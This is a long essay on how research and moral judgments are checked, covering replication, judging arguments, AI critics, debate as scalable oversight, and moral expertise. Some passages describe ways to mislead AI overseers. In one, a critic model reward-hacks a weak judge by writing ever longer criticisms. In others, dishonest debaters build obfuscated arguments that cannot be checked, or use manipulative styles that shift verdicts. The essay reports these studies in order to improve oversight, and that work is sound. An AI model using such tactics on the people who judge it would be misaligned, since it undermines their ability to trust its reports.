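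Repeating a calculation is much faster than repeating an experiment. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, an AI agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. Someone then has to check whether those concerns are right. Even when a calculation reproduces perfectly, only a measurement can show whether its model describes the world.

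Replication also can't settle whether a result was worth finding, since trivial results often replicate well. Scientists have to wait to see whether other people find a use for it. This evidence takes time to accumulate, and it favors papers that reviewers liked, because researchers are more likely to read and build on work that appears at a leading conference. Cortes and Lawrence could find only 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. If any of the other 584 contained an important idea, citations wouldn't reveal it.

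## Judging arguments, alone and with an opponent's criticism

An editor who can't repeat an experiment still has to judge whether the paper's argument is sound. Psychologists have studied this skill using small logic problems with known answers, and some think people are much better at judging arguments than at making them.

### People who rejected their own arguments

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber proposed that people evolved the ability to reason mainly so that they could argue with one another. Speakers can start with a weak argument, because a listener who isn't convinced will explain why, and they can then improve it. Listeners have more reason to be careful, since a bad argument could mislead them. If this is right, people should judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own.

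This is hard to test, because other people's arguments may really be worse. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by tricking people into judging their own arguments as if they were someone else's. They had 237 people answer five logic problems online, each with five possible answers, and explain their choices. The participants then saw each problem again, along with their earlier answer and an answer and explanation from "another participant". On one problem, the answer and explanation attributed to the other participant were the person's own, and the answer shown as their own was one they had never given.

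Slightly more than half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones, so they weren't rejecting arguments indiscriminately.

In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer, wrote an argument for it, and could then change their minds. Writing the argument hardly helped, as they changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones. They were then shown their own arguments as if someone else had written them. Those who didn't notice rejected 43% of their arguments for right answers and 69% of their arguments for wrong ones.

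People were clearly stricter when judging arguments than when writing them, but they still weren't very good judges. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and bad arguments, was about 63% in both experiments, compared with 50% for a coin flip. In the first experiment, the share of people with the right answer rose from 41% to 62% after they judged the arguments. That comparison makes judging look easier than it was, because people chose from five answers at first, then mostly between two, one of which was always right.

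The participants also thought they had given a different answer, so they disagreed with the argument's conclusion. Their disagreement may have made them careful, rather than the belief that someone else had written the argument. Trouche and colleagues think that people judge an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it.

### Why groups do well on logic puzzles

In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back? Most people choose E and 4, or only E. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could break it.

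In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9% of students working alone solved a version of this puzzle, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If each student had a 9% chance of solving it alone, only about 40% of groups would include someone who could. So the groups must have done more than adopt the answer of a member who already had it. In some groups, the members probably worked it out by criticizing one another's answers.

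Discussion works well here because anyone who hears the argument about the 7 can confirm it without trusting the person who makes it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) point out that a mathematical proof from a scoundrel convinces a competent audience as much as one from an honest person. When they and their colleagues attributed equally strong arguments to trusted and distrusted sources, the source didn't seem to affect how people rated the arguments.

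People's own beliefs have a much larger effect, which psychologists call belief bias. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether a conclusion followed logically from two statements. When the conclusion was believable, people accepted 89% of the valid arguments and 71% of the invalid ones. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 56% of the valid arguments and 10% of the invalid ones. Balanced accuracy was 59% for believable conclusions and 73% for unbelievable ones.

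Belief bias affects people even on logic problems, which have right answers. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* cites several studies in which people also rated everyday arguments higher when they agreed with the claim. A voter reading an argument for a rent cap usually already has an opinion about rent caps.

People can also disagree about which argument is more persuasive when both support the same conclusion. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared 180 pairs of AI-written legal arguments, each pair supporting the same side of the same dispute, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs. If each graduate chose the first argument about half the time, Cohen's kappa was about 0.11. If one argument in each pair really was more persuasive, the graduates' error rates must have averaged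 at least 22%.

### AI models as judges of philosophical arguments

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether utilitarianism is true, but they often agree about which arguments for and against it are important. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) builds on this observation. It suggests that people can judge philosophical arguments with less controversy than conclusions, especially if they know the existing debate. It also suggests that asking a narrow question, such as how central an argument is to the issue, can help.

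Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses such ratings to test AI models. According to Epoch AI, the test contains 560 short texts defending a position and 1,461 arguments against them, on topics such as decision theory and AI safety. Experts gave 2,140 ratings, and a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and theirs.

More than half of the arguments have only one expert rating. If a single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.6, even a model that perfectly predicted the experts' consensus would have a correlation of only about 0.77 with individual ratings. A high score would also show only that the model agrees with the experts, who could be wrong.

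*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that training a model on these ratings made it agree more closely with the experts on arguments it hadn't seen. Most of the improvement came from recognizing poor arguments, many of them written by AI. The model kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the arguments, so it wasn't relying only on style. Learning to reject a bad objection to utilitarianism may be much easier than learning to tell a good one from an excellent one.

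Models can also judge arguments about equally well for different reasons. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models compare arguments on their logic, rhetoric and contribution to the discussion. Some models agreed only weakly with the large Llama model but matched human judgments about as well as it did. Combining such models might therefore help more than asking one of them repeatedly.

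A counterexample is the closest thing in philosophy to the card with the 7. Many philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose someone looks at a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours ago. They have a justified true belief about the time, but most philosophers would deny that they know it. The reader can reject the definition after considering this one case, without searching through every possible case.

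Producing valid counterexamples is difficult for AI models. Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a model look for counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts, while another copy repaired the definitions. Human experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid. With a counterexample, the experts had a smaller question to answer, but they still had to use judgment, because nobody can look up whether a person in an imaginary case has knowledge.

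### How a critic helps a judge

In adversarial critique, a person or model has the task of finding faults in an argument. This critic can show a judge where a flawed argument fails, as a counterexample does for a definition. Suppose a legal memo makes 60 claims and one is wrong. A judge working alone has to check about 30 claims on average before reaching it. With a good critic, the judge has to check only the claim the critic objects to.

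A critic can also point out omissions, which reviewers and AI models often miss. If a critic names a precedent that the memo left out, the judge can read that precedent and decide whether it matters.

If the critic finds nothing, the judge can be less sure of the verdict. Suppose half of all memos have a serious fault, and the critic finds the fault in 70% of those and never raises a false alarm. Of 100 memos, 65 will get no criticism, and 15 of those (23%) will be faulty.

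*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) found that people who saw a model's criticisms identified about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone. The paper also compared the same model's ability to write a good answer, tell good answers from bad ones, and explain what was wrong with a bad one. The results suggested that even large models had information about an answer's faults that they couldn't or didn't express as criticism, which would leave a judge with no criticism of those faults to check.

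Two years later, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues report that people preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time on mistakes that a model had made naturally. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Human reviewers working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

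*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. A strong model attempted programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solutions. A second copy of that model either endorsed or criticized each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution.

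The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which weights right and wrong solutions equally. It also shows how often the judge worked through the solution itself before reaching a correct verdict, instead of summarizing what the other models wrote.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
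| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less often when there was a critic. With only five pairs, the researchers couldn't tell which of these problems mattered more. The gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions.

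In all five pairs, the strong model was right more often when checking solutions than when producing them. Elasky and colleagues found that this difference didn't predict whether the strong model's criticism helped the judge. A critic needs an advantage over the judge, and a model can be better at checking solutions than at producing them without having that advantage.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the two models kept arguing, the judge reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time in the pairs where the critic helped. This suggests a single good criticism may be enough, at least for code and logic puzzles.

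A critic can also learn to win without being right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) trained one model to write mathematics solutions and to criticize them for a weaker judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, and the judge then stayed accurate for longer than without a critic. But a word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle fault.

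### Debate, step by step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested a more ambitious use of criticism in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It works as follows:

1. A person asks a question that is too hard for them to answer.
2. Two copies of an AI model defend opposed answers.
3. Each copy attacks a claim the other has made, and the other defends it with more detailed claims.
4. They continue until they disagree about something small enough for the person to check.
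5. The person chooses a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The change's author traces the calculation and defends the result. The critic then objects to one step, which relies on a software library, and the author cites the library's manual. The critic replies that the manual describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can look up the version in a minute without understanding the program.

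Narrowing the dispute like this can greatly reduce the amount of checking. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. The author splits the argument in half, the critic picks the half with the mistake, and they repeat this with that half. After ten rounds only one step is left to check, because 2^10 = 1,024.

Irving and colleagues proved that, in theory, debate lets a judge settle far harder problems than written proofs alone. A judge who can only do quick checks can use written proofs to settle problems in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle all of PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never overlook a mistake. The researchers hoped that real debaters would find it harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

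The best-known early success was *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two models read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who couldn't see the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

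Much of this improvement probably came from the judges learning what was in the story. The debaters could quote it, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges received reliable evidence they had lacked. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can also read the text.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the single adviser had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. That standard is easy to beat, because half the time the judge heard only a defence of a wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped on questions about a text the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed on mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge had the same information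 as the debaters.

### Debates about disputed claims

More recent experiments have tested debate on questions where people start with strong or mistaken opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged claims such as whether homemade masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. In some sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for the claim and another argued against it. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer.

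In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they balanced the numbers of people who began with true and false general beliefs about it.

| Study | Help the judge received | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
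| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser didn't. The gain in the second study looks larger than it is because the judges started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. Only about 90 people judged these debates, so the final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing.

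Rahman and colleagues' results also show why a single adviser is risky. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, while judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. So judges could tell good advice from bad only to some extent. Judges with mainstream views changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with one adviser and 9% of debates.

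Judges were more accurate when they were confident. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but this excluded almost three-quarters of the verdicts. The ten researchers who scored AI safety proposals for Baig and colleagues also agreed more when they were confident. Combining several judges' votes after a debate, and giving confident judges more weight, raised accuracy to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

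AI judges benefited less reliably. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When several copies of Claude discussed a debate, copies in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of different models, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often.

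People also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's speeches in a more manipulative style, for example by adding length or jargon, without changing the facts of the story. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so an ordinary debater might have less influence, though one trained to win could have more.

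All three studies needed right answers to score the judges. Scientific papers provided the answers for the COVID-19 claims, and the detective stories came with solutions. The judges also knew less than the debaters, who had read the scientific sources or the stories. Debate therefore seems to help people judge disputed facts they don't know much about. Nobody has shown that it helps two well-informed people decide whether a rent cap is fair, since there would be no right answer to compare their verdicts with.

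### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can fail even on questions with right answers. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The debaters who defended wrong answers found a strategy that the researchers couldn't stop. They made long arguments that both sides knew had to contain a mistake, though neither side could find it. The researchers called these obfuscated arguments.

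Their simplest example uses a huge number, the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so it must have smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there are none below a certain size and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor, and nobody has a practical way to do that.

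The judge now hears one debater say that the argument is sound and the other say that it contains an error somewhere. An honest debater with a long, correct argument could face the same objection. Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 has a 2% chance of finding it.

A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where its mistake is. They choose a plausible subclaim that would support their answer and is about as likely to be true as false. They argue that it is true, then repeat the process with other subclaims. After enough repetitions, several of the subclaims will be false, and any of those may be hard to refute.

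Length can also make an honest argument less convincing. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only about 74% sure of the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often right to be 90% confident in something they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, because their confidence rests on experience and concepts the layperson doesn't have. A doctor who has seen thousands of rashes may be in this position.

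Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem with prover-estimator debate. One model, Alice, breaks her claim into parts. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that part until a person judges the last and smallest claim.

Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which one. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to choose one part to attack, and would have been wrong nine times out of ten. Now he can give each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, so his estimate will be off by ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw in the same way again, his next estimate will be off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size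 of his error, so she gains very little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold his own against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has. The cost is that he can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many of their parts. Alice can be sure of winning an honest argument only if it is "stable", meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion:

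chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × the largest chance that any one part is wrong

An argument is more stable when ρ is smaller. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 8%, even if the studies share the same mistakes. But if an argument has 100 steps and needs all of them, ρ is 100, and a 2% chance of error in each step puts no limit on the chance that the argument fails.

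Many arguments in science and law may be stable enough because they rest on several pieces of evidence. Long philosophical arguments often won't be, because every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of such arguments anyway when the steps depend on fuzzy judgment.

The proposal is still only theory, and its history shows how hard long arguments are to check. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three other researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake.

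### Criticizing the criticism

If a criticism is easier to judge than the work it criticizes, a criticism of that criticism may be even easier to judge. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 32 university graduates with multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some people answered the questions. Others compared two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third group did the same with two critiques.

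Accuracy rose at each level. But each level also drew on more people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared each level with a majority vote that took about the same total effort.

| Exam | Answering | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 87% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 79% | 84% | 84% |
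| Visual patterns | 65% | 75% | 80% | 77% |
| Civil service | 70% | 84% | 86% | 85% |

The second level of criticism beat the vote by at most four points, or two to three of the 64 questions in each exam. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more people work on each question, not from criticism of criticism being easier. The work became somewhat quicker in four of the five exams, though, and people felt more confident at higher levels.

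People could also use criticism to judge an AI model that outperformed them. On hard mathematics questions, people working alone got 44% right and the model Qwen2.5-72B got 63%. People who reviewed two of the model's answers got 69% right. Those who reviewed its critiques got 70%, and those who reviewed its critiques of critiques got 66%, so the extra levels of criticism added little.

AI models gained little from criticizing themselves. Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer 56% of the time when only one of the two answers under review was right, and 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But a chain of critics can't help much if each critic accepts the previous one's judgment.

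### When judging the criticism is just as hard

Critique, debate and recursive critique all assume that the judge can answer the final question more reliably than the original one. That is reasonable when the final question is which version of a software library is installed. But Bowkis and colleagues pointed out that some parts of a fuzzy task may be fuzzy too, and they consider it an open question how common this is in alignment research.

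In a debate about a rent cap, one side might say that the cap will reduce construction, and the judge can look at what happened in other cities. The evidence may be unclear, but the question is narrower than whether to adopt the cap. The other side might reply that helping today's tenants matters more than building homes for future ones. To assess that reply, the judge has to weigh today's tenants against future ones, which is what the judge originally needed help with.

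The Thai bar examiners who disagreed about the refrigerator answer were in a similar position. They had all noticed the missing citation, so a critic who pointed it out would have told them nothing new. Arguing that the omission mattered a great deal would only have meant taking the strict examiner's side.

Criticism can still help in such cases if the judge has overlooked something. A minister who had never thought about future tenants may make a better decision after hearing about them. But once the minister knows everything relevant, a critic can only argue about how much each consideration matters, as often happens in moral disputes.

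Before relying on a critic, researchers could test whether it makes judging easier by asking several qualified judges to rule only on its criticisms. If the judges disagree about whether the criticisms succeed as much as they disagree about the original work, the critic probably hasn't made their job easier. If they agree much more about the criticisms, the critic may have found a smaller question that they can answer, though they could still all be making the same mistake.

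## Checking moral judgments

Moral disputes often continue after everyone has heard the same facts and arguments. Suppose a man with HIV tells his doctor that he often skips his medication and will never tell his wife he has the virus. The doctor breaks confidentiality and warns her. The hospital's ethics committee has to decide whether the doctor was right.

The facts are the easiest part to check. People with HIV can't pass it on through sex while treatment keeps the virus suppressed, so the committee should find out how much virus was in the man's blood. Other facts are harder to establish, such as how many patients would avoid HIV tests if they heard that doctors break confidences. But members who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about how large the wife's risk had to be to justify breaking a promise.

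The committee could also check the doctor's reasoning, which might go like this:

1. A doctor may break a confidence if that is the only way to protect someone from serious harm.
2. The wife was in danger of serious harm.
3. Warning her was the only way to protect her.
4. So the doctor was allowed to warn her.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Writing them down also makes it easier to notice that the third is doubtful, because the doctor could have given the man a week to tell her himself. But a colleague who thinks doctors may never break a confidence could argue just as logically that the doctor was wrong. Checking the logic can't show who has the better first premise.

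Philosophers test a premise like that by comparing it with their judgments about other cases. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, describes the best-known version, John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. People go back and forth, revising either their general principles or their judgments about cases, until the two fit together as well as possible. For example, the doctor's principle might also allow a doctor to report a patient who drives home drunk every Friday. A committee member who objects to that could limit the principle to cases where a particular person is in danger, or accept that the doctor should report the driver.

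Like other consistency tests, this can expose a conflict that someone had never noticed, but it compares judgments only with other judgments. A member who cares most about patients' trust and one who cares most about preventing harm could each revise their views until they were consistent, and still disagree about the wife. Cholbi contrasts this with science, where researchers can test a theory against observations they agree on. In ethics, the closest equivalent to an observation is a judgment about a case, but people usually look for moral guidance when they can't agree on those judgments.

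The committee could instead put the doctor's reasoning aside and decide the question afresh. It would have more time than the doctor had, and it could take the facts from the doctor's notes instead of gathering them. But it would need the same moral judgment as the doctor. If it disagreed with the doctor, its view would only be a second opinion, like that of the appeal judge who prefers seven years to five.

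### The credentials problem

That leaves asking an expert. A client who can't judge a bridge can hire an engineer, so perhaps the committee could ask a professional ethicist. The objection to this is known as the credentials problem:

1. Someone who relies on an expert needs a reason to believe that the expert is more reliable than they are.
2. In most fields, results can provide that reason. A farmer who knows nothing about meteorology can count how often the forecast rain arrives.
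3. Nobody has an independent record of the right answers to disputed moral questions.
4. Without one, the only way to find out whether an adviser's answers are right is to judge the questions yourself.
5. People who need a moral expert can't judge those questions reliably, and people who can judge them don't need the expert.
6. So the people who need a moral expert can't identify one.

Cholbi explains the fifth step by pointing out that experts can evaluate one another's claims, while a non-expert who defers to them admits that she can't fully evaluate the evidence.

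The problem might help explain why people are happy to defer to a physicist but uneasy about deferring to someone else on abortion. *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (McGrath 2011) treats this unease as a puzzle for people who think morality is a matter of fact. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation: deferring to someone no more reliable than yourself is suspicious in any field.

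The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because a non-expert may have indirect evidence. One kind is whether an adviser agrees with them on clear cases. Cholbi thinks nearly everyone knows there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring people and in favor of keeping promises. The committee can therefore reject an adviser who sees nothing wrong with lying to patients for fun. But ethicists on both sides of the HIV case would pass this test, so it can't help the committee choose between them.

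The committee could also look at how an adviser reaches conclusions. In *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, Lohmar (2021) notes that someone deciding whether to become a vegetarian may spend weeks gathering facts, looking for biases and talking to friends, because they expect to judge better afterwards. Moral philosophers spend far more time on such questions, know the literature and face criticism from colleagues. Lohmar concludes that moral philosophers are more reliable than the average person, though perhaps not as reliable within their field as doctors or engineers.

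This is a good reason to expect fewer careless mistakes. It is less clear that it also leads to the right answer in hard cases, since philosophers who have all done this work still reach opposite conclusions. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports that the vast majority of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries believe in moral expertise, and that they think philosophical training helps people acquire it. But philosophers have an interest in the answer, and they disagree about what the expertise consists of.

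Bias may be more useful evidence, because a non-expert can detect it without knowing the right answer. If an ethicist changes her verdict when someone rewords the question, one of her two verdicts must be wrong. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) set a similar standard for philosophers, that their intuitions should be less likely than other people's to depend on irrelevant factors. An adviser who met that standard could still be consistently wrong, but failing it would be a good reason to doubt the adviser's judgment.

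### Philosophers and irrelevant details

Some philosophers expected their profession to do well on such tests, comparing themselves with mathematicians and physicists, whose judgments we trust even when laypeople make mistakes. Rini examines this argument in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem, in random order. In one, you save five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a track where it kills one person. In the other, you save them by pushing a hiker in front of it or by dropping someone through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally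 bad).

Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. The first response saves 200 of them for certain, and the second has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. The two descriptions are meant to be equivalent.

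| Participants | Verdict | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | Chose the gamble | 79% ("will die") | 32% ("will be saved") |
| Other academics | Chose the gamble | 83% ("will die") | 43% ("will be saved") |
| Ethics specialists | Gave both trolley cases the same rating | 56% (switch second) | 26% (switch first) |
| Other philosophers | Gave both trolley cases the same rating | 52% (switch second) | 42% (switch first) |

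The wording affected philosophers about as much as it did other academics. The order of the trolley cases seemed to affect ethics specialists more than other philosophers, but that difference could be due to chance. Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the effects were no smaller for them.

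If the order changed the verdicts of 30% of the specialists, their error rate must have averaged at least 15%. This figure is rough because the comparison included only 99 specialists. The experiment can't show who was right, because it measured only whether their verdicts were stable.

Disagreement about principles suggests a higher error rate. About 60% of the philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. If the doctrine is either right or wrong, at least 40% of them were mistaken.

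The order of the cases didn't detectably change philosophers' views about this doctrine, although it had in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), an earlier study by the same researchers. General principles may therefore be more stable than judgments about particular cases. Participants spent only a minute or two on each case, while Lohmar's argument concerns people who study a question for years and discuss it with colleagues. The study is good evidence that training doesn't protect quick judgments from irrelevant details, but weaker evidence about conclusions that philosophers reach slowly.

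AI models can fail the same kind of test. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to small changes, such as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

### Recognizing cruelty

People seem able to recognize some wrongs without an expert. Someone who sees a guard beating a prisoner for amusement knows at once that it is wrong, without needing a theory of punishment. McGrath (2004) argues in *Moral knowledge by perception* that if people have any moral knowledge, they get some of it by perception.

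Moral work is probably easiest to check, compared with producing it, when a reader can point to a counterexample. To design a fair pension system, a government has to balance the interests of millions of people over decades. A reader who finds a clause that leaves disabled widows with nothing can object to it in a minute, and others can see the problem without being able to write a better law. As with Heawood's map, one counterexample is enough to show that something is wrong. But a policy that passes this check may still be unjust in ways that are hard to see in any single case, such as a slightly unfair division of costs between generations.

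History suggests that people can miss even flagrant wrongs. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a protest against slavery. They argued mainly that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Anyone could follow this argument, but the Quaker meetings that received the protest declined to act on it. Quakers in the Philadelphia region didn't forbid members to own slaves until 1776.

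Enslaved people knew, without help from philosophers, that they were being treated cruelly. The people who failed to recognize that slavery was wrong were largely those who profited from it or had grown used to it, and their opinions counted as the consensus. A reviewer of a policy might therefore learn more from the people it would harm than from a larger number of people it wouldn't.

Professional consensus can also reverse within two decades. Donald Oken's *What to Tell Cancer Patients* (1961) reported that 90% of doctors surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), by Dennis Novack and colleagues, reported that 97% of doctors given the same questionnaire at another American hospital preferred to tell them. If the right answer was the same both times, the doctors' error rates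 must have averaged at least 46% across the two surveys.

But the right answer may have changed with the facts, because treatment had improved and a diagnosis was less hopeless. Most people today would still say that the doctors of 1961 wronged their patients by deciding for them what they could bear to know. That is also a moral judgment, made by today's standards, so past mistakes don't provide an independent standard for checking moral judgments. They do show that near-unanimous agreement among experienced professionals isn't enough to settle a moral question.

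### Ratings of moral advice

Several experiments have asked people to judge moral advice without knowing who wrote it. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They showed GPT-4, a model from 2023, one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style, then had it respond to the same dilemmas.

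The judges were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 academics and clergy with experience in ethics. Some rated the usefulness of single answers on a seven-point scale. The AI's answers averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be chance. Others chose between the two answers to each letter, and preferred the AI's 57% of the time. The online group chose the AI's answer 59.6% of the time and the ethics experts 55.5%, but only 11 experts made these choices, so their result could also be chance.

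These ratings measure approval. An answer can be useful because it is kind, clear or full of things the reader hadn't considered, and still recommend the wrong action. In the HIV case, thoughtful letters for and against warning the wife could both get six out of seven. Meincke and colleagues also acknowledge that their judges rated the substance and the writing together.

A second experiment, with 642 people, showed that approval depends partly on the name attached to the advice. Participants preferred the AI's answer 53.7% of the time when they didn't know the sources and 46.8% of the time when they did. The answers were the same in both cases, so at least some participants were responding to something other than the quality of the advice. *A moral Turing test* describes a similar effect with older models, where people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written,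 regardless of who had actually written them.

Style can raise approval too. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to that study, attributes the result to the model's style. Polished writing would have the same effect on a committee choosing an adviser.

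### Scoring the reasoning

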